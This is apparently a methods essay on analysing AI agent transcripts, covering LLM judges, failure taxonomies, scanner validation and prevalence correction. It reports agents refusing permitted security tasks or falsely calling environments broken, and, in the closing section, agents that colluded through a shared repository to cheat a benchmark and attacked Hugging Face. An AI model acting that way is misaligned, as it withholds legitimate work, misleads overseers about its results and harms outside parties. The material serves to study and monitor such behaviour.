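Suppose one judge corrects 12 answers and spoils 5. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 14% of the time, so the hypothesis fails. If two more judges give identical answers, the pooled counts become 36 and 15. The probability drops to about 0.5% and the hypothesis passes easily, even though the extra judges added no information.

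Real judges fall between identical and independent. A standard formula, which Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies to panels of language models, gives the number of independent judges that $k$ correlated ones are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}},$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli found that nine judges from seven model families were worth only 2.2. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies, which makes the three worth 1.4. Both studies used other tasks, so the figure for Diplomacy could be higher or lower.

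Yan and colleagues justify pooling by citing the rise in the judges' agreement from 0.04 without a hypothesis to 0.61 with one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When all three judges agreed, they were right 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the judges understood the hypotheses similarly. But if they respond to the same cue in the same passage, their answers aren't three independent pieces of evidence about the agent.

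Using the majority answer for each pair would avoid the problem, because the test would then count 50 observations, one per pair. In one of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference was significant in 79% of samples under a test that pooled the votes, and in 52% under a test that counted each item once. A similar correction could lower the pass rates for all three kinds of hypothesis, but it wouldn't necessarily remove the gap between them, because pooling made the test easier to pass for all three.

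### Putting the hypotheses in a prompt

As a final test, Yan and colleagues added descriptions and examples of ten of the behaviours to an untrained agent's instructions as advice. Playing as France, the same model scored an average of 38.20 without the advice and 43.65 with it, an increase of about 14%.

The statistics don't match the description of the experiment. The paper reports 20 games, ten with the advice and ten without, and gives $t = 2.91$ and $p = 0.006$. With the published standard deviations of 8.06 and 2.24, the calculation for $n$ games on each side is

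$$t = \frac{43.65 - 38.20}{\sqrt{(8.06^2 + 2.24^2)/n}}.$$

This gives 2.91 if $n$ is 20 and 2.06 if $n$ is 10. With ten games on each side, $p$ is between 0.05 and 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Either the experiment had 40 games or the reported significance is too strong, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

Even with 40 games, the result would be weak evidence about which hypotheses are right because, as the researchers acknowledge, the experiment changed ten things at once. Transluce changed only one suspected cause when it added missing packages to InterCode. The paper attributes all ten hypotheses to meta-features, but two of them, hostility to Germany and risk-taking, closely match hypotheses from the summaries. The examples also don't always fit their headings. In one under "Calculated Risk-Taking", the agent plans to "secure safe moves, avoid early conflict".

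The advice also made the instructions much longer and included about 30 examples of Diplomacy play, which might help an untrained agent regardless of what they illustrated. A useful control would be a prompt of the same length, with the same number of examples, built from behaviours that showed no trend over training.

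## Building a list of failure types: people's categories and a model's

The Diplomacy study produced separate hypotheses about one training run. But developers who want to count failures or compare systems need a fixed list of types that different readers will apply in the same way. Social scientists build such lists from interviews and field notes using grounded theory, a method that draws categories from the material rather than from an existing theory.

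The work begins with open coding. Readers go through the material and attach a short label to anything relevant. They then compare their labels, merge those that mean the same thing, and write a definition for each one they keep. The finished list is called a codebook. (Social scientists call the labels "codes", but "label" avoids confusion with computer code.)

Merging labels can remove a failure from the list. Suppose two people read the invented run in which an agent copied the maintainers' fix from the project's history. One labels the action "restores a newer version of a file" and the other "copies the official fix". Both labels are accurate, but if the two people merge them under the first, anyone who uses the codebook later will record the copying as routine file handling.

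### Six people and 200 transcripts

People built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) this way in 2025. It covers systems in which several agents exchange messages to work together. The MAST team collected 200 transcripts from seven popular open-source frameworks, on tasks including mathematics problems and software repairs, and six experts labelled them. A run counted as a failure if the system didn't achieve what the task intended. The transcripts aren't a random sample of how people use agents.

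The transcripts averaged over 15,000 lines each, or about 3 million lines in total. *LOGOS* (Pi, Yang and Nguyen, 2025), a later attempt to automate this work, reports that the experts spent more than 20 hours each. If they had spent exactly 20 hours each and split the transcripts between them with no overlap, each expert would have had to read about 25,000 lines an hour. They must have spent far longer or skimmed, and a reader who skims can easily miss an inconspicuous failure in the middle of a long transcript.

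MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: specification problems, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. An earlier version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 modes in four groups, based on five systems and four annotators. The list became shorter as the evidence grew, so the number of types depends partly on how finely people divide them.

Three annotators independently labelled the same 15 transcripts to test whether different readers would apply the labels the same way. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88.

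### Cohen's kappa

Two readers sometimes agree by chance, especially if a label is rare and both usually answer "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the invented example below, two readers go through 100 transcripts and decide for each one whether an agent ignored another agent's input.

| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: yes | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Reader A: no | 10 | 70 | 80 |
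| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 transcripts, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.85. Reader A answers "yes" 20% of the time and reader B 25%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "yes" to 5% of the transcripts (0.20 × 0.25) and "no" to 60% (0.80 × 0.75), so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.65. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} = 0.57.$$

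A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. MAST's kappa of 0.88 is high, so its definitions were clear enough for three people to apply consistently. But 15 transcripts can't test all 14 labels equally well. A failure that occurs in 1% of transcripts has an 86% chance of being absent from all 15, and the kappa would then provide no evidence that readers can recognise it.

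### The same job without people

LOGOS automates the whole process. It cuts each transcript into chunks of 2,048 words and has a language model write 20 labels for each chunk. It embeds the labels and clusters them with k-means. Within each cluster, a smaller model compares similar labels to determine whether they mean the same thing, one is a special case of the other, or they are different. LOGOS merges the equivalent labels and places special cases under general ones. If a label appears in fewer than six items, LOGOS absorbs it into a more general label or, if there isn't one, deletes it. The model then rereads the transcripts with the existing labels as suggestions, to encourage reuse.

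Pi and colleagues found that labels that were reused more captured less detail. They built codebooks from one part of each text collection and applied them to the rest. On average, 89% of the labels from LOGOS were used on the new material, compared with 21% of the model's raw labels. But an LLM judge scored the LOGOS labels lower for how completely they covered each item, at 0.57 compared with 0.67 for the raw labels.

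For the comparison with MAST, LOGOS analysed transcripts the MAST team had released. After five rounds it had 286 labels, which a language model grouped into 30 clusters. A model then matched these clusters to MAST's 17 entries (the 14 modes and the three groups). An entry counted as recovered if at least one cluster matched it. The best set-up recovered 15 of the 17 entries (88.2%), and the average was 80.4%. The researchers also checked the matches by hand.

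All three groups had matches. The table gives the matches for the individual modes, with the cluster names shortened.

| MAST failure mode | Matching LOGOS clusters |
|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | Row misprinted |
| Disobeying the role specification | Row misprinted |
| Step repetition | Repetition and looping |
| Loss of conversation history | Context and memory breakdowns; incomplete data |
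| Unaware of termination conditions | Stop-condition gaps; resolving ambiguity |
| Conversation reset | None |
| Failing to ask for clarification | Clarification failures; resolving ambiguity |
| Task derailment | Objective drift; overgeneralised reasoning |
| Information withholding | None |
| Ignoring another agent's input | Peer input disregarded; resolving ambiguity |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | Reasoning–action inconsistency; weak synthesis |
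| Premature termination | Premature stopping; weak self-correction |
| No or incomplete verification | Skipped verification; insufficient testing |
| Incorrect verification | Faulty verification; calculation errors; weak proofs |

The first two rows of the published mapping are misprinted. Their names, "Opening & Greetings" and "Founder Introductions & Credentials", belong to a set of start-up pitch videos in the same appendix. The total of 15 is correct only if LOGOS recovered both of the modes that should be in those rows. That is plausible, because LOGOS has one cluster for specification failures and another for role violations. LOGOS therefore recovered at most 12 of the 14 modes (86%), and the correctly printed rows confirm 10 (71%).

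The two missing modes may be hard to see in a short passage. A reader can't tell that an agent withheld information without knowing what the agent had learned, perhaps thousands of words earlier. A conversation that resets may look like one that is just starting. LOGOS writes its first labels one chunk at a time, so it could have missed both. The minimum of six could also have removed them if they were rare.

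### Was the comparison blind?

The first 12 of the 30 clusters match, one to one and in the same order, the 12 MAST modes that LOGOS apparently recovered. Twelve clusters in random order would match this way about once in 479 million tries, so the order is not a coincidence. Someone may have renumbered the clusters after matching them to MAST, which would be harmless. But if the model that grouped the 286 labels had access to MAST's list, the result would show only that LOGOS can sort labels into known categories. The paper's description doesn't make clear which happened.

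Repeating the grouping with a model that has no access to MAST would answer this. Another useful control would be to ask a model for 30 common agent failures without showing it any transcripts, then match that list to MAST. If the list also scored near 88%, most of the apparent recovery could come from general knowledge and lenient matching. The mapping seems somewhat lenient, since it counts the cluster about ambiguity as a match for three modes, including not knowing when to stop.

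### Eight clusters with no human counterpart

Eight LOGOS clusters match nothing in MAST. They cover:

- ethical and legal reasoning
- missing edge cases
- handling of login credentials
- wrong assumptions about outside software
- complex data structures
- exception handling
- overconfident claims
- limited exploration

Pi and colleagues argue that unmatched clusters are often "a feature, not a bug", because exploratory work should find things that experts overlooked. As an example, they say that LOGOS splits a broad expert category, "External Tool Error", into the clusters on credentials and outside software. But MAST has no such category, and the mapping leaves both clusters unmatched.

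Several of the eight are probably real failures outside MAST's subject. Missing edge cases and poor exception handling are faults in the programs that agents write, whereas MAST is mainly about how agents work together. Others may be padding, because LOGOS requests 20 labels per chunk even if only three things in it are worth labelling. Readers can't tell a discovery from padding by the cluster names alone, so someone has to read the transcripts behind them.

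Another check is whether a supposed failure type is just as common in successful runs. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built their own list of failure types automatically from 3,211 failed runs. They then had a model look for errors in 500 successful runs without telling it the outcome, and it found at least one in 91% of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successes and failures. In 8% of successes and 60% of failures, an agent stuck to a wrong framing after a correction, which makes this a much better candidate for explaining why runs fail. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, because the prompt for failed runs assumed that something had gone wrong. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only the large gaps.

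### A codebook from people and a model together

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, May 2026) presents a codebook for everything agents do, including ordinary behaviour. Its 10 broad categories, such as planning and evaluating, divide into 46 middle-level and 120 narrow ones.

| Version | Broad | Middle | Narrow | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 6 | 17 | 53 | Starting list from an existing theory of language agents |
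| V2 | 6 | 6 | 35 | Uniform wording |
| V3 | 13 | 13 | 113 | New labels from research papers |
| V4.1 | 11 | 60 | 146 | Three-level hierarchy |
| V4.2 | 10 | 46 | 120 | Duplicates merged, rare labels merged or removed |

A language model extracted 780 sentences about agent behaviour from 35 research papers. The researchers had set aside seven of these papers, with 116 sentences, for testing. They discarded eight more as off-topic and used 565 sentences from the other 20 to build the codebook. For each sentence, the model suggested an existing label or a new one and quoted the words that supported it. One of six researchers then checked the quotation and accepted, renamed or replaced the label, or discarded the sentence. The researchers acknowledge that seeing the model's suggestion first may have introduced bias.

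Two authors tested V4.1 on sentences from the reserved papers. In their second batch of 15, kappa was 0.53 for broad categories and 0.48 for middle ones. They spent about an hour and a half discussing the ambiguous definitions, and V4.2 includes the rules they agreed on. On 20 new sentences, their agreement rose to 0.87 and 0.72. The model's agreement with the main human annotator was 0.74 and 0.71. These figures are imprecise because each sentence accounts for five percentage points of raw agreement.

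The labels come from researchers' descriptions of agents, not directly from transcripts. Gao and colleagues point out that papers may emphasise what an agent is designed to do and omit low-level behaviour. A paper is more likely to mention that its agent "reflects" than that it copies answers from a project's history.

The researchers also tested the labels on quotations from real transcripts. The table gives kappa at each level, with a range where they compared several models.

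| Who labelled the quotations | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| A person and a model | 0.66–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.27–0.33 |
| Two models | 0.69–0.85 | 0.64–0.80 | 0.59–0.76 |

At the narrow level, models agreed with each other much more than people agreed with each other or with the models. The three rows use different quotations, and the models' row includes only passages that all three models had picked out, which may have made agreement easier. Models may also tend to interpret text in similar ways, as the Diplomacy judges may have done.

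Combinations of labels can still describe a failure that no single label covers. In one run, the agent recognised that it couldn't test its repair and submitted it anyway. The researchers looked for this pattern in 32 runs and found it in four of 16 failures and one of 16 successes. A link between the pattern and failure is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence is weak, because a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

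### Agreement on an incomplete list

Cohen's kappa measures how consistently readers apply the labels they have. If the codebook has no label for copying an answer, two readers may both call it "retrieving information", and this counts as agreement. Merging two labels that readers confuse can raise kappa, although the shorter list distinguishes fewer behaviours.

A better test of completeness is to ask people what went wrong before showing them the list. Pitre and colleagues did this with 200 random failed runs, each read by three people. When they compared the descriptions with their codebook, 93.4% of the errors fitted a narrow label and 98.1% fitted a broad category. This is good evidence that the codebook covers what people commonly notice. But the percentages count individual errors, so common types dominate them. They also exclude errors the readers missed and rare types absent from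 the 200 runs.

### When new material stops producing new labels

Researchers often stop adding to a codebook when new material no longer produces new labels, a point called saturation. Gao and colleagues tested for it by having the model apply V4.2 to all 116 reserved sentences. This produced no new broad categories, and any new middle-level ones were minor variations. They concluded that the codebook had reached initial saturation at the broad level and was close to it at the middle level. They didn't expect saturation at the narrow level.

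The test was easier than it sounds. Thirty of the 116 sentences had already been used to revise V4.2, and the reserved papers came from the same conferences and keyword search as the others. A small test set is also likely to miss rare behaviours. If one sentence in 500 describes a particular behaviour, a random set of 116 sentences has a 79% chance of not including it.

Pitre and colleagues also report that their broad categories stabilised relatively quickly. This is weak evidence that the list is complete, because they specified all six categories at the outset and drew only the narrower labels from the runs. They warn that other subject areas may reveal new narrow types. A saturation test also can't detect a type that the researchers missed in all 3,211 runs.

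All three projects also deliberately favour common labels. LOGOS removes labels that appear fewer than six times, Gao and colleagues merged or removed rare ones, and Pitre and colleagues include a quality score that rewards categories covering at least 5% of the runs. This suits a codebook for comparing systems, because a label that applies only once is of little use there. But a new kind of failure may first appear as a label used only once, and statisticians can use the number of one-off types to estimate how much remains unseen. Researchers could keep the discarded labels in a separate file, with links to the transcripts, and this would take almost no extra work.

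## Measuring how often a behaviour occurs: the UK AI Security Institute's log analysis

A list of failure types doesn't show how often each failure happens. In April 2026, Dubois and colleagues from AISI, CAISI, METR and elsewhere published a seven-step guide to going from first noticing a behaviour to counting how often it occurs. Their running example starts with unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. Agents had command-line and Python tools, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, no time limit and unlimited guesses at the flag, so a tight budget was unlikely to explain the low scores.

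| Step | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Asked whether something had made the scores invalid |
| 2. Prepare a database | Collected 1,247 complete transcripts from four models on 15 capture-the-flag challenges |
| 3. Explore the logs | Read low-scoring runs, found agents declining steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway, and tried a keyword search |
| 4. Refine the question | Narrowed it to refusals |
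| 5. Develop a scanner | Wrote a rubric for an LLM judge and tried it on 10 transcripts, then 20 |
| 6. Validate the scanner | Compared its answers with a person's on 400 transcripts |
| 7. Use the results | Counted refusals for each model |

The keyword search missed refusals that were worded in unexpected ways, and the wording varied especially between generations of models. The LLM scanner that replaced it sorts runs into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes real progress), indirect refusal (the agent avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (the agent never attempts the task). The scanner reads the whole transcript because an agent that objects early may comply later. In the first trials, it sometimes carried on with the security task instead of grading the run, so the researchers clarified its job in the prompt.

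### What a near-perfect score leaves open

One researcher labelled the 400 transcripts by hand. The scanner chose the right category 99.0% of the time, and its F1 score for whether a refusal had occurred was 0.998. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is 1 only if both are perfect. Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the scanner's model but credit the score to Claude Sonnet 4, and they describe the labelled set as 25% of the data, although 400 is 32% of 1,247.

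Refusals must have been common in the labelled set. If the researchers calculated F1 in the usual way, a score of 0.998 on 400 transcripts means that the scanner made one mistake and correctly flagged between 200 and 332 refusals. At most 200 runs without a refusal were therefore available for measuring the false-positive rate, which is the share of runs without the behaviour that the scanner flags. Even if it flagged none of those 200, the true rate could be 1.5%, because a scanner with that rate has about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. A false-positive rate of 1.5% hardly matters when half the runs contain the behaviour, but it would produce more false flags than true ones if only 1% did.

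While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some models gave up and claimed that the task was unsolvable or the test environment was broken. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this and reran the scanner on the same labelled set. A wider definition can raise the refusal rate even if the agents' behaviour stays the same. GPT-4o's InterCode environment did lack packages, so the new definition might also count an agent as refusing when it stopped and honestly reported the problem.

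The final counts show which models refused, but not how much refusals lowered the scores, since an agent that refused might have failed anyway. Dubois and colleagues suggest rerunning the affected tasks. Reruns would measure this effect if they changed only something that made refusal less likely, such as the wording of the instructions.

### Inspect Scout and the labelled set

The researchers used Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI developed with Meridian Labs. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the tool can scan thousands of transcripts in parallel and includes ready-made scanners for refusals, for signs that an agent knows it is being tested, and for attempts to use missing commands. The simplest LLM scanner has a model answer one yes-or-no question about each transcript. Scout collects the answers in a table, with an explanation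 and links to the relevant messages for each. It also saves the settings so that someone else can repeat the scan.

Scout can compare a scanner's answers with human labels as it runs. Meridian Labs' *Workflow* explains that Scout's main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of negative cases the scanner correctly leaves unflagged. The invented scanner in the introduction found 75% of the reward hacking and left 98.5% of the other runs unflagged, so its balanced accuracy would be 87%. But half of its flags were wrong, so evaluators should also look at precision, which Scout reports separately.

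The way people choose and label test transcripts can make a scanner look better than it is. Meridian Labs' *Validation* describes picking transcripts that make good examples and treats the resulting score as a "rough heuristic" for judging prompt changes. Hand-picked examples tend to be clear, so the score may not hold for ordinary runs. Scout also lets people add labels while they look at the scanner's results, so they have already seen its answer. Dubois and colleagues advise hiding both the scanner's answer and the researcher's expected result from labellers. For subjective behaviours, they recommend using several labellers and measuring their agreement with a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but can handle more than two people.

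Researchers also need separate transcripts for tuning a rubric and testing it. If they revise a rubric to fix its mistakes on 400 transcripts, its score on those 400 will probably improve, even if the revision doesn't help with new ones. Scout lets users divide their labels, so they can revise the rubric on one part and set the rest aside to test the final version. Dubois and colleagues describe no fresh test set for their wider definition of refusal, so its accuracy is less certain than the 0.998 suggests.

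### Reading the runs that the scanner didn't flag

To estimate recall, someone has to read unflagged runs. Dubois and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, drawing separately from groups such as flagged and unflagged runs so that each is well represented. The labelled set then has a different mix from the full collection, so the analyst has to correct for the difference. Suppose, in an invented example, that a scanner flags 300 of 10,000 runs and a person reads some flagged runs and some unflagged ones.

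| | Runs | Read by a person | True cases among those read | Estimated true cases in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 100 | 80 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 9,700 | 200 | 2 | 97 |

Within the labelled set, the scanner found 80 of 82 true cases, so its recall appears to be 98%. After scaling up, it found 240 of about 337 true cases, a recall of 71%. The estimated prevalence is 3.4%.

Precision and recall both need intervals. Precision is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%. The interval for recall is far wider because the recall estimate depends on only two missed cases. Finding 2 in 200 is compatible with a true rate of 0.1% to 3.6% among unflagged runs, or about 12 to 350 missed cases. Even if precision were exactly 80%, recall could be between 41% and 95%. If the person read 2,000 unflagged runs, ten times as many, and found 20 cases, the range would narrow to between 62%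 and 80%.

Lawyers have the same problem when they use software to search for relevant documents. They use the term "elusion rate" for the share of left-out documents that are relevant. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a help page for one such program, lists it beside precision and recall. In the example the elusion rate is only 1%, but with 9,700 runs left out, that means 97 relevant runs were missed.

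When a behaviour is too rare for a random sample to contain many cases, Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner first. For example, to find agents that cheat by looking up answers online, an evaluator could flag every run that used the internet and then read the flagged runs. This takes less work than reading every run, but it can't find cases the scanner misses.

### Correcting the flagged rate

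An evaluator who knows a scanner's error rates can use them to correct its raw count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also shows, it takes only a little algebra. Let $p$ be the true prevalence, $r$ the recall and $a$ the false-positive rate. The scanner flags a share $r$ of the true cases and a share $a$ of everything else, so the flagged rate is

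$$f = rp + a(1-p), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{f-a}{r-a}.$$

If a scanner with a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 1.5% flags 5% of runs, the corrected prevalence is

$$\frac{0.05 - 0.015}{0.75 - 0.015} = 4.8\%.$$

The correction is small here because there are nearly as many false flags as missed cases. The two are equal at a prevalence of $a/(a + 1 - r)$, which is 5.7% for this scanner. The raw rate is too high when prevalence is below that level and too low when it is above. Most of the misbehaviour evaluators worry about is probably much rarer than that, so a raw count from such a scanner will usually overstate it.

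The formula becomes unreliable when the flagged rate is close to the false-positive rate. The table gives the corrected prevalence for three slightly different false-positive rates, with recall fixed at 75%.

| Flagged rate | If $a$ = 1.0% | If $a$ = 1.5% | If $a$ = 2.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.7% | 25.2% | 24.7% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.4% | −0.3% |

The choice of $a$ hardly changes the estimate for the common behaviour in the top row, but in the bottom row the estimate ranges from about one run in 90 to an impossible negative number. Few evaluators could tell which column is right. For example, if a scanner flags 15 of 1,000 runs that a person has confirmed don't contain the behaviour, the 95% interval for $a$ is about 0.9% to 2.5%, which includes all three values in the table.

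Lee and colleagues give an interval for the corrected rate that includes this uncertainty. Before some small-sample adjustments, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{(r-a)^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of runs scanned, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labelled runs without and with the behaviour. Take the bottom row with $a$ = 1.5%, 10,000 scanned runs, and 1,000 and 100 labelled ones. The estimate of 0.4% then has an interval from zero to about 1.5%, and 89% of the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about false positives. Scanning a million runs instead of 10,000 would barely help. Labelling more runs without the behaviour would help much more, and Lee and colleagues describe a way to use a small pilot set to decide how many of each kind to label.

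When a behaviour is rare, a simpler remedy is to have a person read every flagged run and discard the false positives. A flagged rate of 1.8% in 10,000 runs, for example, gives 180 runs to read. After this check, the false-positive rate no longer matters, but the evaluator can only estimate how many cases were missed by reading unflagged runs.

### Error rates that differ between models

Comparing two models adds another risk, because a scanner may make more mistakes on one than on the other. Suppose both models misbehave in 2% of runs and the scanner catches 75% of those cases for each, but it wrongly flags 3% of model A's other runs, because of A's style, and only 1% of model B's. The scanner then flags 4.4% of A's runs and 2.5% of B's. An evaluator who corrects both figures using the average false-positive rate of 2% would estimate a prevalence of 3.3% for A and 0.7% for B, a fivefold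 difference, although the true rate is 2% for both.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this among judges marking answers to benchmark questions. On biology questions, one judge's recall minus its false-positive rate (with correct answers as the positive class) was 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3. In the biology comparisons, a shared correction led to the wrong model being ranked higher, with high confidence. Marking answers differs from detecting misbehaviour, so a behaviour scanner's errors could vary by more or less than this. But the wording of refusals differs between generations of models, which is a good reason to expect some variation.

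Evaluators should therefore label a sample from each model, and from each kind of task if they want to compare tasks. Fiedler suggests checking whether the judge's quality differs between models before using one correction for all of them, though finding no difference in a small sample doesn't prove there is none. Dubois and colleagues add that anyone who changes a scanner's model needs to validate the scanner again.

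### Transect's timeline of one long run

A rate summarises many runs but doesn't show how a single long run unfolded. Pilditch and colleagues built Transect on top of Scout to show this, and AISI released it in October 2026. Transect numbers the model outputs in a run and displays several kinds of information in rows along that sequence. Some rows show data taken directly from the log, such as token use, messages from a human operator, and the points where the software condensed the agent's earlier work. Others show activity labels from an LLM judge. A reader can click on a label to see the part of the transcript it came from.

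The analyst writes the categories, their definitions and some background on the task in a reusable file called a Spec. One Spec serves a whole family of evaluations, so every run gets the same categories. The judge is a separate setting, and Transect can use one model once, the same model several times, or several different models.

The demonstration uses the paper-writing run described in the introduction, which was almost 13 million tokens long. The agent, Claude Opus 4.7, had to invent a way to detect when changes in incoming data were making a deployed model less accurate. The timeline shows that the agent spent a long time sorting out permissions with the operator's help, then built and tested, and finally wrote and reviewed. Self-review and writing took up roughly three quarters of the 14.5 million tokens that Transect counted as new work (a measure that includes some of what the agents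 read). Coming up with solutions took about 22,000 tokens, or 0.15%.

The judge labelled two of the 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. In both, the main agent was planning theoretical work on a detector it had already proposed, and it handed the work to a sub-agent. Pilditch and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of sustained hypothesis generation. The researchers who ran the original evaluation had similarly concluded that the agents wrote thorough papers about negative findings and had few new ideas.

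This is reasonable evidence that the main agent rarely focused on forming hypotheses. It is weaker evidence about the system as a whole, because sub-agents did most of the work and the activity labels cover only the main agent's outputs. Transect assigns a sub-agent's tokens to the activity the main agent was doing when it started the sub-agent, so a hypothesis that a sub-agent produced during a programming task would count as programming. Claude Opus 4.7 was also the judge, and it may apply the same definition of a hypothesis as the agent.

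In another comparison, which doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, the researchers looked up the references in the agent's manuscript and in the human-written paper on the same problem. They found no match for 18 of the agent's 46 references, compared with 4 of the 69 in the human paper. A missing match doesn't prove that a reference is invented, but reviewers can use it to decide which references to check.

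### Choosing an analysis after seeing the results

Pilditch and colleagues warn that language models give analysts many choices, including which model acts as judge, how to word the rubric, whether to label single tool calls or longer stretches, and which statistics to run. Each choice may be defensible, but an analyst who sees the results along the way can keep changing the analysis until it produces a good story, perhaps without noticing. Statisticians call this problem the garden of forking paths.

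Three judge models, four rubrics, three units of analysis and two statistical tests give 72 possible analyses. If only 20 of them were independent and two agents behaved identically, there would be a 64% chance that at least one analysis showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The real chance may well be lower because analyses of the same transcripts overlap, but readers who see only the published analysis can't tell how many others the analyst tried.

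A fixed Spec prevents some of this, because the analyst can't define a hypothesis more loosely for one agent than for another. Readers can also check the definition. Transect keeps the judge's prompts and answers, so others can re-examine the labels without paying for new ones.

An analyst can still try ten Specs and publish only one. Pilditch and colleagues advise developing categories on one set of transcripts and testing them on another, but they acknowledge that the software doesn't enforce this. Docent's analysis plans don't prevent selective reporting either, because a plan documents the analysis that someone ran and not the ones they abandoned.

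Standardised defaults can also bias results. By default, Transect analyses the earliest successful attempt at a task, which suits a study of how agents succeed but could hide a common way of failing. Its built-in scanner for dividing a run into phases processes at most 300 characters of each message, so it could miss an admission at the end of a long one. Analysts who accept these defaults will all get results with the same bias, and that consistency may make the results look more trustworthy.

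Transect does include one useful test of an arbitrary choice, which is to replace the category names with neutral codes while keeping the definitions. This shows whether the judge was responding to a word like "hypothesising" rather than to its definition. Pilditch and colleagues say that evaluators need to measure the effect of such choices, but their own demonstration covers a single run and mostly doesn't measure it. They found little work on new ideas with both sets of categories, but the same judge applied both sets to the same outputs.

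A stronger test would be to publish the Spec before the runs, then repeat the analysis under every reasonable combination of settings and report the full range of results. For the paper-writing run, that would mean using judges from other companies, allowing more than one label per output, and also labelling the sub-agents' work. If hypothesis formation still made up well under 1% of the outputs, the finding would not depend on how the researchers set up the analysis.

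## Investigating an incident with AI analysts: the Hugging Face attack

Evaluators can write down their categories before a planned test, but investigators of an unexpected incident have to develop theirs while reading the logs, often with little time. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a public example. It covers an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

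In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a stated weakness in a program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages in a shared software repository, and they used these messages to work out ways of cheating. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. On July 11, hundreds of agents began attacking Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how ExploitGym scored their work. About 700 had taken part by July 13, when Hugging Face shut them out. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released its own 37-page account on August 26, the same day the outside investigators released theirs, according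 to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. The copy of the board had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to fit the board's length limit. Together, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

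Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each had only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, so a model could in principle read the same text in just over three minutes. The investigators estimate that they used $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of a model), which OpenAI provided free. This works out to about $300 per transcript, though the credits also paid for repeated readings and follow-up work.

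The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. They ran it over the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time to look for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to alert them. Sol picked out relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent, also running on Sol, then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of others, looked up the surrounding text and wrote a report.

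The investigators read these reports and some of the passages they were based on. But the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators had little time to read the final analysis. They say they delegated heavily to "often-unreliable AI agents", and that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without the agents.

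### How the dataset grew

OpenAI selected the transcripts, and its first selections left out most of the attack.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators learned about completeness |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | Too little to draw confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 | The set contained a minority of the activity in the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | The set covered nearly all the agents that used the main board |

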